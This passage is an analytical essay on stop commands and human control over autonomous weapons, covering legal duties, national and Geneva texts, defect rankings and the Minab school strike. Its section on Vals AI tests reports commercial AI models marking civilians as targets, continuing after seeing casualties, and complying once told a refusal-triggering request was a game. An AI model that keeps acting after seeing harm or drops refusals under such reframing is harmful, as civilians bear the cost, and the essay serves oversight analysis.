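Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, and Paul Scharre set out another version in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They started from the way armed forces use existing weapons, so that the standard would not condemn ones that few people object to. Their three conditions are:

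1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

Meaningful human control does not require a stop command, since an unguided bomb can meet all three conditions without one. Having a stop command is also not enough, because a crew can have a working abort and still lack the information that the second condition requires. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case lacked that information.

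A stop command matters most for the third condition. If a programme relies on an operator to catch the software's mistakes, the weapon is under effective control only if the stop command works and the operator has practised using it. A broken stop command would therefore violate the standard for a supervised gun but be irrelevant for a shell.

The second condition is also weak when a weapon flies for so long that the operator's information goes out of date. Horowitz and Scharre apply the condition to the decision to use the weapon, but don't say how long that decision remains informed.

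Horowitz and Scharre also wrote that some people regard meaningful human control as a way of complying with the existing law of war, while others want it to be a separate requirement. On the first view, a weapon without a stop command is acceptable whenever its use is lawful, whereas on the second, a state could violate that requirement even if every target was lawful.

### Reasons and responsibility

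Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a more general theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons.

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires that its outcomes be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them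 responsible for its effects.

Suppose an operator sees that a munition has mistaken a fire engine for a radar. A working stop command lets the operator's reason for sparing the vehicle change what the munition does, so it helps the system track human reasons. But a system could also track those reasons by reliably recognising fire engines and leaving them alone. Under the theory, people can have meaningful control over a machine that nobody is steering or watching.

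Sensors cannot detect some reasons to stop an attack, such as a ceasefire that begins during the flight, so a munition on a long mission needs some form of communication to respond to them. Instead of a stop command, it could carry a permission to attack that expires every five minutes unless an operator renews it. After a ceasefire, the operator would stop renewing the permission, and the munition would stop attacking within five minutes. As with refusing approval, the absence of a signal leads to the safe result, but an enemy could end the mission by jamming the renewals.

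A stop command is not sufficient for tracking if the operator lacks the time or evidence to use it. It also does not guarantee tracing. If the operator never learned how the software confuses vehicles, and the engineers who knew never expected the software to be used near a fire station, there may be no single person who satisfies the tracing condition.

The theory also implies that a weapon that tracked its commander's deeper reasons well enough might do better by ignoring a tired operator's mistaken stop command, which many officers would dislike. The off-switch game describes the same conditional obedience without the moral language. A rule that operators can always stop the weapon doesn't allow this. The rule is also easier to test, because engineers can measure whether a munition turns away on command but have no agreed way to measure how well it responds to moral reasons.

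### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. The same duty applies if it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

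States and lawyers disagree about whether the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, means that people must be able to recall a weapon. One side argues that the duty lasts until the attack is over, and that a commander should not be able to escape it by choosing a weapon that makes compliance impossible, such as a munition that nobody can contact after launch. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. If a commander has two otherwise equal munitions and can recall only one, the requirement on the choice of weapons favours that one.

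The other side replies that armies have always fired bullets, shells and bombs that they cannot call back, and that no state understood the protocol to ban these weapons. The duty falls on people, who can cancel an attack only if they have the power to do so. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with the authority and "practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty, gives a similar rule that parties must do everything feasible to cancel.

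The British reading is hard to fault for a shell. For a munition that operates for four hours, it has an odd result, because the duty requires less of an army that can do less after launch. The rule on choosing weapons reduces this problem, since a commander who cannot cancel an attack later has to be surer beforehand and so must set tighter limits at launch.

How long the duty to cancel applies depends on when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. If the launch starts a single four-hour attack, the duty covers new facts that become apparent at any point in those four hours. If each dive is a separate attack, the duty applies for only a few seconds at a time, and it is harder to identify the person who decided on the attack. The first view fits the protocol better because Article 57 is addressed to people who plan and decide, and they act at launch.

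The word "apparent" leaves a further gap. Unless the duty of constant care includes a duty to keep watching, the law requires more of an army with a video link, which may learn that a target is a fire engine and then has to act, than of an army without one, which would not find out.

The protocol does not bind every state. The United States has never ratified it, and Türkiye is not a party either, as its delegate reminded other states in Geneva in September 2026.

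The most defensible reading of Article 57 is that people must use a stop command if they have one and the facts change, but that not every weapon needs one. On this reading, the article also counts against choosing a weapon without a stop command when a recallable weapon would do.

### How official documents word it

Under the US directive, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. American officials deliberately chose "judgment" over "control." In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group of government experts, the United States argued that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that an operator can exercise judgment without controlling a weapon by hand. A captain who decides to switch on the automatic gun has exercised judgment, but other rules determine whether anyone must also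 be able to switch it off.

One of those rules is that military AI should be "governable", which the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020 as one of its five ethical principles for AI. NATO included a similar principle in its 2021 AI strategy. In 2023 the US State Department launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. China set out its position in a 2022 working paper for the Geneva group, Britain in a defence policy paper of the same year called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and the Red Cross in a May 2021 statement.

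| Position | What it provides on stopping | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US "governable" principle | The ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour | Who or what does it, and how fast |
| NATO strategy | The ability to take steps such as disengagement or deactivation | Whether another step can replace deactivation |
| Political Declaration | Safeguards such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by deactivating the system | Whether a state needs this particular safeguard |
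| China | A weapon is unacceptable if, among other features, nobody can terminate it once it starts | The status of weapons that people can stop only some of the time |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement", through live supervision or limits set in advance | Which contexts call for live supervision |
| Red Cross | Effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | How quick "timely" is |

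The US wording became less specific over successive drafts. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that proposed the principles in 2019, recommended "human or automated" disengagement. The Defense Department dropped those words, so the adopted version leaves open whether a person must be able to disengage the system. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, called on states to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate systems. By November, the declaration gave deactivation only as an example of a possible response.

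The governable principle also covers only unintended behaviour. A munition that attacks the type of truck its commander chose is behaving as intended, even if a ceasefire began ten minutes earlier. Article 57 covers cases like this, where the machine is working but the facts have changed. A stop function built only for malfunctions would satisfy the principle but leave the operator unable to perform the legal duty under Article 57.

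China comes closest to making the stop command the test of a weapon. Its working paper lists five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes or exercises control during the whole task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it can learn from its environment and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

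China's category of unacceptable weapons is very narrow if a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall into it. Adding a stop button would take a weapon out of the category, even if the button worked only in clear weather and over short distances. The ban would also not cover a weapon that nobody could stop if it did not learn. China's description of acceptable weapons is stricter than anything in the American documents, because it requires that people be able to suspend the weapon at any time. Most loitering munitions with a radio link fall between the two categories, since an operator can usually stop them while they search for a target but not in the last seconds before impact or when the link is jammed.

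Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Its delegate repeated this at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under this position, a state could decide that limits set before launch are enough control. The British delegate at the same meeting concentrated on keeping the consensus that states had reached the week before and did not discuss stopping weapons.

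### Changes in Washington in 2026

In a January 2026 memo on military AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tolerated "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. Human Rights Watch reported in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

A memo can leave out a requirement without cancelling the directive that contains it. President Trump's order to update the directive also implies that it is still in force. The 2023 edition therefore applies until the department amends, replaces or cancels it, and weapons programmes must meet its standard of human judgment. The memo may still affect what officials enforce, especially if their superiors judge them by how quickly they adopt AI.

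Replacing the directive could matter more than the memo. If a new edition dropped the requirement for human judgment but kept the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, designers who wanted the exemption for supervised defences would still have to let operators end an attack in time, but designers of other autonomous weapons would have less reason to do so.

The Pentagon was also in dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, which would not let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth directed officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the department soon signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

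That conclusion goes further than the dispute. Anthropic objected to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement, and its stated objection was not about how an operator stops a weapon. A contract that permits any lawful use does not repeal the directive, but it removes one extra limit. The weapon is then restrained only by law and by the department's own rules, which the department can change.

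Congress has mostly required the defence department to keep it informed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, and the act for 2025 added annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision requires a weapon to have a stop function. The five-second minimum before an engagement that ARI proposed to Congress in April 2026 would go further, but it would not guarantee that anyone could end an engagement once it had begun. An amendment that guaranteed this would need to set a deadline for stopping and specify what happens when the link is down.

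### The deactivation clause in the Geneva drafts

The experts who met in Geneva from 2024 to 2026 considered a provision on deactivating autonomous weapons. In its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) listed measures by which states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One was to make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

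The "and/or" means that a munition can comply either by destroying itself after a set time or by letting an operator stop it. A munition with no radio that destroys itself after 30 minutes would therefore comply, even though the timer wouldn't protect the crew of a fire engine it attacked in the tenth minute. Requiring both features would have ruled out every autonomous munition without a link, including those that commanders had confined to ten minutes over a column of tanks. A better compromise might let a weapon do without a stop command only if its flight is too short for the situation to change much.

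Other measures in the December draft would have made a stop command easier to use, including understandable interfaces, training in the weapon's limitations and steps against automation bias. Under another measure, the weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. This would help prevent a learning system from extending its own permission after an operator had withdrawn it. The draft used "should" for all of these measures, and the group had agreed that no part of the text was final until all of it was.

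When the last session began, paragraph 36 of the draft still included the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon, according to Bonnie Docherty's summary. She urged states to keep it in a statement on 1 September 2026, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asked states not to lose the detail in that paragraph.

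Two days later the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a revision. Delegates broadly supported it, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland, Austria and Belgium called the revision a minimum or an imperfect compromise, while the American delegate wanted to check that it stated legal principles accurately. The chair moved the paragraphs on human control from the afternoon's reading to an informal meeting that evening.

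The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of that week. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. It lists the references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the late cuts. The adopted report still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment.

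Human Rights Watch does not list deactivation among the cuts, which is weak evidence that the clause survived. When Türkiye put its understanding of the text on record on the last day, it described item (d) of paragraph 36 as the one on mission parameters, but item (D) in the December draft was deactivation. The drafters could have moved the clause down the list or dropped it. The following week, In den Bosch's public summary mentioned measures for exercising human control without naming them. The adopted text, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is non-binding, so even a surviving clause would not oblige any state to build a stop function.

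Cutting the references to design, development and reliability would weaken the clause in any case. A stop function has to be part of a weapon's design, so a text that omits design and development covers less of the stage at which engineers build it. Without the references to reliability, a state could claim that a stop command that works half the time satisfies the clause.

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the terms "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. This position allows for weapons that lose contact after launch. It is also compatible with a duty to stop a weapon while contact exists, but Türkiye did not say whether it accepts such a duty.

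### What counts as an autonomous weapon in the new text

The report's definition does not depend on whether a person can stop the weapon. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch recorded the understanding that a system's capability determines whether it meets the definition, regardless of what it was designed for.

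A ship's gun that can fire by itself therefore appears to fall within the definition even while a sailor supervises it. Under the Chinese approach, by contrast, a weapon is not in the unacceptable category if it can be terminated. Including supervised weapons makes sense if the aim is to regulate them, because rules on timely deactivation would be pointless if every weapon with a stop button were exempt.

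The new wording also makes it harder to know which components a stop command has to reach. Earlier drafts referred to a "functionally integrated" combination. The adopted version covers components "operating together", which EJIL: Talk! argues could include a changing network in which one sensor finds the target, another checks it and a third unit attacks. It may be impossible to list the components of such a network in advance. If an operator deactivates the attacking drone, the rest of the network may still assign the target to another one.

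### The arguments over a treaty

Supporters of a treaty want common rules before armies come to depend on these weapons. In September, Austria told the other parties that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without negotiations would not resolve the outstanding issues. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, made a similar case about weapons becoming entrenched in military practice. According to ThePrint, in den Bosch explained in March that some states also see an accountability gap in existing law, because it places duties on states and people but not on machines.

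The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. An autonomous weapon might attack the bus after the soldiers have left and it has returned to ordinary use. A stop command could prevent this only if somebody noticed the change in time, while a ban on attacking buses would work even without a communications link to the weapon. The ICRC regretted that the draft no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature.

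Opponents argue that existing law already covers these weapons. Russia sees no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions and believes autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. The United States and Russia favour national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States also sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

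National guidelines have a practical advantage over a treaty for regulating stop functions. A state can set one deadline for a ship's gun and another for a loitering munition, and revise both as the technology changes. A treaty with 128 parties would probably use a word like "timely" instead of specific deadlines. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance with a treaty, because a software update could disable a stop function without visibly changing the weapon.

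However, states have a reason not to act alone. A government whose munitions break off their attacks when jammed may lose battles to an enemy whose munitions continue, so each army has an incentive to choose weapons that nobody can recall. Only a common rule addresses that incentive, and it might not be enough if nobody can verify compliance. Russia prefers to let each state decide the form of control, which would leave the incentive in place.

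Existing law already meets part of the case for a treaty, because it forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to cancel an attack when they learn of a mistake. But it does not clearly require them to make cancelling possible. A short protocol establishing that duty would add more to the law than a long one that restated the rules on attacking civilians, and it might be easier to agree on.

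### Two more years

By September, 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 parties, or about 55% of the total. The conference decides by consensus, so a majority could not impose a treaty on the rest.

The experts' two-year mandate from the November conference also lets them recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

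The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. It pointed to a resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. That committee votes by majority and cannot bind states to a treaty, so the resolution showed broad political support without changing what Russia or the United States had to accept in Geneva.

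The experts could help most on stop commands by settling the choice that the December draft left open with "and/or". They could require that people be able to deactivate every autonomous weapon, or accept a built-in time limit instead. If they accept a time limit, they will have to decide how long a weapon may keep searching when nobody can deactivate it, even if the war has ended.

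## Is a failed override really the most serious defect?

None of the main official documents on autonomous weapons ranks a failed override above every other defect. Under the US Department of Defense directive, designers should minimise the "probability and consequences of failures" of any type. Military Standard 882E grades a fault by the harm it could do and the protection that remains. China's working paper comes closest, but it gives the impossibility of terminating a weapon the same weight as four other features.

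The closest published claim that a failed override is the most serious defect is in the Eurasia Review opinion article. It suggests that the first clear sign of lost control over AI may be "an operation that continues after the responsible human has ordered it to stop." But the first sign of a problem isn't necessarily the worst. The article also describes four levels of failure: an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention, and a system that nobody can bring back under control. A failed intervention is the third level, so the article treats the fourth as worse.

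In the think-tank paper *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Küsters and Conradie write that "the primary failure" of military AI is in human oversight, not technology. They blame automation bias, political resistance to accountability and opaque systems, among other things, so their criticism covers much more than failed stop commands.

The claim that a failed override is the most serious defect therefore has to rest on its arguments.

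### The last barrier

A munition can hit a fire engine by mistake only if its recognition software, the limits set before launch and any approval step have all failed to prevent the strike. A stop command is then the last protection.

A protection is not more important just because it comes last. If four independent protections each let through one error in ten, then one error in 10,000 causes harm, and removing any one of them raises that to one in 1,000.

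The stronger argument is that a stop command works whatever the cause of the error. Training a system on new data to recognize fire engines will not keep it from attacking ambulances, but an operator can call off an attack on either. The operator can also call off an attack on a correctly identified enemy truck after a ceasefire. A stop command works even if the designers did not foresee the mistake, which matters most for weapons that use neural networks.

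### Errors that repeat

Every munition with the same software can make the same mistake, whereas a gunner's misjudgement usually affects only that gunner's own shots. Without a stop command, the harm can spread until somebody finds another way to end it.

How much a stop command helps depends on how many weapons are already active. If an army owns 500 munitions and 20 are in the air when the first one hits a fire engine, a phone call to the launch crews can keep the other 480 on the ground, so only those still in the air need a stop command. A single munition that destroys itself in its first attack can't be stopped afterward. The case for treating a failed override as the most serious defect is much stronger for an armed vehicle or a gun, which can repeat the error until its ammunition runs out.

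Identical weapons also have identical stop functions. A coding fault that blocks the command in one munition will probably block it in all 20.

### Responsibility and trust in the tests

When a commander could stop an attack but lets it continue, an inquiry can examine that decision. If the stop command fails, the commander can still answer for launching the weapon, as an artillery commander does, but questions about what happened afterwards go to the weapon's engineers and the officials who approved it. This is a good reason to want a stop command on a weapon that flies for hours, but a weaker reason to rank its failure as the most serious defect, because a commander also cannot properly answer for an attack if the screen showed the wrong target.

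A failed stop can also cast doubt on other test results. Stopping is one of the easier functions to test, since a single command should always produce the same kind of result. If a weapon passes its stop trials and then fails to stop in service, its testers may also have been careless with functions that are harder to test.

To put invented numbers on this, say that one programme in ten tests carelessly. A careless programme lets a faulty stop function into service half the time, and a careful one does so one time in 50. After a stop fails in service, the chance that the programme was careless rises from 10% to

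(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 74%

The army would then have good reason to repeat the recognition tests as well. But that depends on why the override failed. If the cause was a worn pin, the army would learn something about maintenance but very little about how well the software was tested.

A good record of obeying stop commands also doesn't show that the rest of the system is reliable. A munition could break off its attack on command in all of 3,000 trials and still have recognition software that nobody has tested in smoke. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that armed forces have adopted large language models much faster than anyone can test them, and that evaluators should assess whether such systems are fit for purpose in actual conditions of use.

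### A calculation with 10,000 attacks

In a numerical illustration of the last-barrier argument, a force carries out 10,000 attacks and aims 100 of them at the wrong target.

If operators notice all 100 errors and stop 95% of them, five wrong attacks go through. Without an override, all 100 do, so losing it makes the harm 20 times as great.

Next, assume that in one case out of ten the fault that produced the wrong target also disables the stop command. Ten attacks then go through regardless of what the operator does. Of the other 90, 5% go through, which is 4.5. The total is 14.5.

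In the final case, there is no shared fault, but operators notice only 20 of the 100 errors. They stop 95% of those, or 19, and the other 81 go through. Losing the override would add only 19 errors to those 81.

| Assumption | Wrong attacks with an override | Added by losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators notice every error and stop 95% | 5 | 95 |
| The same, but one fault in ten also disables the stop | 14.5 | 85.5 |
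| Operators notice 20% of errors and stop 95% of those | 81 | 19 |

All three cases depend on x, the share of wrong attacks that people stop. Losing the override adds 100 × x wrong attacks, while doubling the number of wrong targets with the override still working adds 100 × (1 - x). Losing the override is therefore worse only if x is more than one half. In the first row, losing the override adds 95 wrong attacks and doubling the wrong targets adds 5. In the last row, losing the override adds 19 and doubling the wrong targets adds 81.

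No armed force is known to have published this share for any weapon. Patriot crews stopped neither of the two wrong engagements in 2003, but two cases are far too few to estimate it, and engagements that other crews stopped in time may never have been made public.

People plausibly notice few errors when they have little time. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), an investigation of Israeli strikes in Gaza, describes a 20-second decision review after an AI system picks out a potential target. It gives no figure for how many errors such reviews catch, so the 20% here remains an assumption.

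### Faults that disable two protections

In the second row of the table, a common-cause failure almost triples the number of wrong attacks, from five to 14.5. A more reliable stop command would hardly help, because even if it never failed for any other reason, the ten attacks with a shared fault would still go through.

Testing targeting and the stop command separately would miss faults that affect both. If the software chose a wrong target in 1% of attacks and the stop failed 5% of the time, multiplying the two rates would give five wrong attacks in 10,000. That figure is correct only if the two failures are independent. Fault injection would give a more accurate estimate.

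Two protections can share a source of information as well as a processor or a battery. If smoke obscures the camera's view, it may mislead both the software and the operator watching the same video. A second camera on the same munition might not help, but a report from soldiers on the ground would. Similarly, if the target database and the officer's map come from the same outdated survey, the officer will confirm the mistake.

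Override failure may share a cause with other defects, which is also a reason not to treat it separately. A fault in the recognition software that also blocks the stop command is worse than a recognition error or a blocked stop command alone.

### Ranking by type or by consequence

Safety engineers can object that defects should be ranked by their consequences rather than by type. A stop command that fails on an empty range with an inert warhead may harm nobody, while a misaimed gun in a crowded harbour can kill dozens.

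The objection is right about defects that engineers understand well, but a default ranking is still useful for defects they don't yet understand. When a stop command fails for unknown reasons, nobody can say whether it will fail once in a thousand flights or on every flight near a jammer, so it makes sense to treat the defect as grave and ground the weapon until engineers find out. This justifies a rule about what to do first, but it doesn't show that failed overrides are the deadliest defects.

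### The school in Minab

No one has reported a failed stop command in the worst recent case of misidentification. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a higher count of at least 168, more than 100 of them children under 12.

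The building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall was built between it and the compound between 2013 and 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images that Livingstone cites, but American databases still listed the site as military. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

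Before the attack, the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps planners choose targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

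It is easy to overstate the part that AI played:

- US officials have confirmed that they used AI to process intelligence and help identify potential targets in the campaign, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* notes.
- Anonymous officials told Bloomberg that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.
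- Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data. An internal US report described by the New York Times also denied that the technology caused the misidentification.
- No published evidence shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, but he was giving an opinion about an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published.

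The reports agree that the military record was wrong and that the people who checked the target did not correct it. This looks like a common-cause failure. The outdated record put the school on the list, and the reviewers who might have removed the school relied on the same record or on software that used it.

A stop command would have been of little use. Operators can redirect newer Tomahawks in flight by satellite link, but someone first has to know that the target is a school. In terms of the calculation, the share of errors noticed was zero. According to Zee News, Palantir's remedy was to add functions to Maven that search the intelligence for inconsistencies a human reviewer may have missed.

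Defenders of the ranking can fairly reply that Minab was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. The missiles flew to coordinates that people had approved, so the case cannot show how much a stop command would help with a munition that finds its own targets. Defenders can also point out that a failed stop usually kills the wrong people only when something else has already gone wrong. Counting deaths by first cause will therefore nearly always rank misidentification above a failed stop, no matter how many lives a working stop command would have saved.

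The Minab strike weakens the argument that an override makes commanders answerable. The American account is that people kept the final say over every target. Yet five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility or released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

### The Vals AI tests

Later that year, researchers tried a simplified version of the same task on commercial AI models. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, covers three kinds of test. In the first, models marked targets in drone images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, a 3D scene the researchers had built with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances. In the second, models reported whether people were visible in a drone's images. Strikes followed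 their positive reports, and the models then saw the results. The third used real satellite images of Minab.

Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. The models seldom refused, and when they did, telling them they were playing a game usually got them to comply. No automatic filter blocked any request.

NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of responses to plain requests, while OpenAI's three models never did. The 69% is 22 of 32 trials, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, so the true rate could be from about 50% to 84%. When researchers called the task a game, OpenAI's models marked the school in 28%, 41% and 34% of responses.

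Vals AI did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in a deployed weapon. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly said in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* that the tests assess image recognition, not the model's part in any real operation. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* adds that the tests do not establish that any tested model contributed to the February strike. The models are also general-purpose, unlike the small recognition program in a loitering munition. And a request to mark military targets implies that there are some, which may lead a model to mark whatever building is there.

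Even so, the tests are relevant to the ranking. A model that marks the same school in most trials is making a consistent error, so an effective check would have to use a different source of evidence, since a second copy of the model would add little protection.

The second point favours the override. Most models in the survey test continued after being shown casualties. GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, although images of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. Opus 5.5 stopped, but only after its reports had led to simulated strikes on four adults and two small children. If software does not reliably stop itself when shown the harm, a person must be able to stop it. The published findings do not describe anyone ordering the models to stop, so they provide no evidence about whether the models would have obeyed.

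Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the emphasis on human oversight distracts from the real problem, that generative AI is too inaccurate for targeting. She says its accuracy is often around 50%. If half of 10,000 attacks were wrong, operators who stopped 95% of the wrong ones would still let 250 through. They would also be cancelling almost half of all attacks, and an army should withdraw a weapon that needs so many cancellations. Khlaaf is right that no override can make up for software this inaccurate. However, her figure describes generative AI in general, and armed forces would have little use for a munition that was wrong half the time.

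AI may also reduce misidentification. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, describes warning systems that look for civilians and can pause an engagement when they detect a risk. Such a system could stop a larger share of errors without relying on a tired operator, provided it has its own sensors. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

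### When failing to fire is worse

The calculation leaves out the other 9,900 attacks, which were aimed at the right targets. If operators mistakenly stop 1% of them, they lose 99 correct attacks, more than the 95 wrong ones they prevent in the best case. A mistaken stop usually wastes a drone if the weapon is a loitering munition, but it can get the crew killed on a ship under missile attack.

On 17 May 1987, two Iraqi Exocet missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's automatic gun was on standby and never fired. An accidental or forged stop command would have left the crew just as exposed, though nobody had sent one in this case.

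Failing to fire can be deadlier than firing by mistake. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Congressional auditors traced the failure to a timing error that had grown while the computer ran for more than 100 hours. Patriot's two mistaken shots in 2003 killed three people, about a ninth as many.

Shooting down one airliner would reverse that comparison. The crews that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 killed 466 people in total. Failing to fire is therefore the worse defect for a ship far out at sea under threat of missile attack, but it may not be for an air defence battery beside a busy airport.

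Supporters of the ranking can answer that a gun that stops without an order also has a defective stop function. This is fair, but it changes the claim, because a good stop command now has to work whenever an authorised person sends it and at no other time. Making a gun easier to stop often makes accidental stops more likely, and ranking override failure as the most serious defect doesn't help engineers decide how easy stopping should be.

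### Weapons that nobody can recall

Armies have always used weapons that they cannot stop after launch, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 restricts their use. The US directive does not apply to unguided munitions or mines. Since soldiers accept shells that they cannot recall, it seems odd to treat being unable to stop a drone as its worst possible defect.

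One reply is that a defect is a departure from what the designers promised. Nobody fires a shell expecting to be able to call it back. But a commander may send an autonomous munition over a town because he expects an operator to be able to stop it, and that decision becomes reckless if the stop command doesn't work.

The other reply comes from the older law of the sea. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing, and floating contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of their users losing control of them. Governments accepted weapons that sailors could not recall, provided they did not stay dangerous indefinitely. By the same reasoning, a munition that loses its link because of jamming depends less on its override if it has a short flight or an automatic time limit.

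### Where the ranking holds

A failed override is the most serious defect when the weapon can keep searching or attacking long enough for a person to step in, operators with a working override would stop most of its mistakes, and a mistaken stop does much less harm than a mistaken attack. Weapons differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Weapon | Most serious defect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
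| Loitering munition that searches for hours with a good video link | Failed override | An operator has time to see the error, and a mistaken stop wastes only a drone. |
| Group of munitions, or an armed vehicle that attacks repeatedly | Failed override | The same error can recur many times. |
| Ship's gun defending a crew against missiles | Failure to fire | The crew may die, and people seldom have time to stop a wrong burst. |
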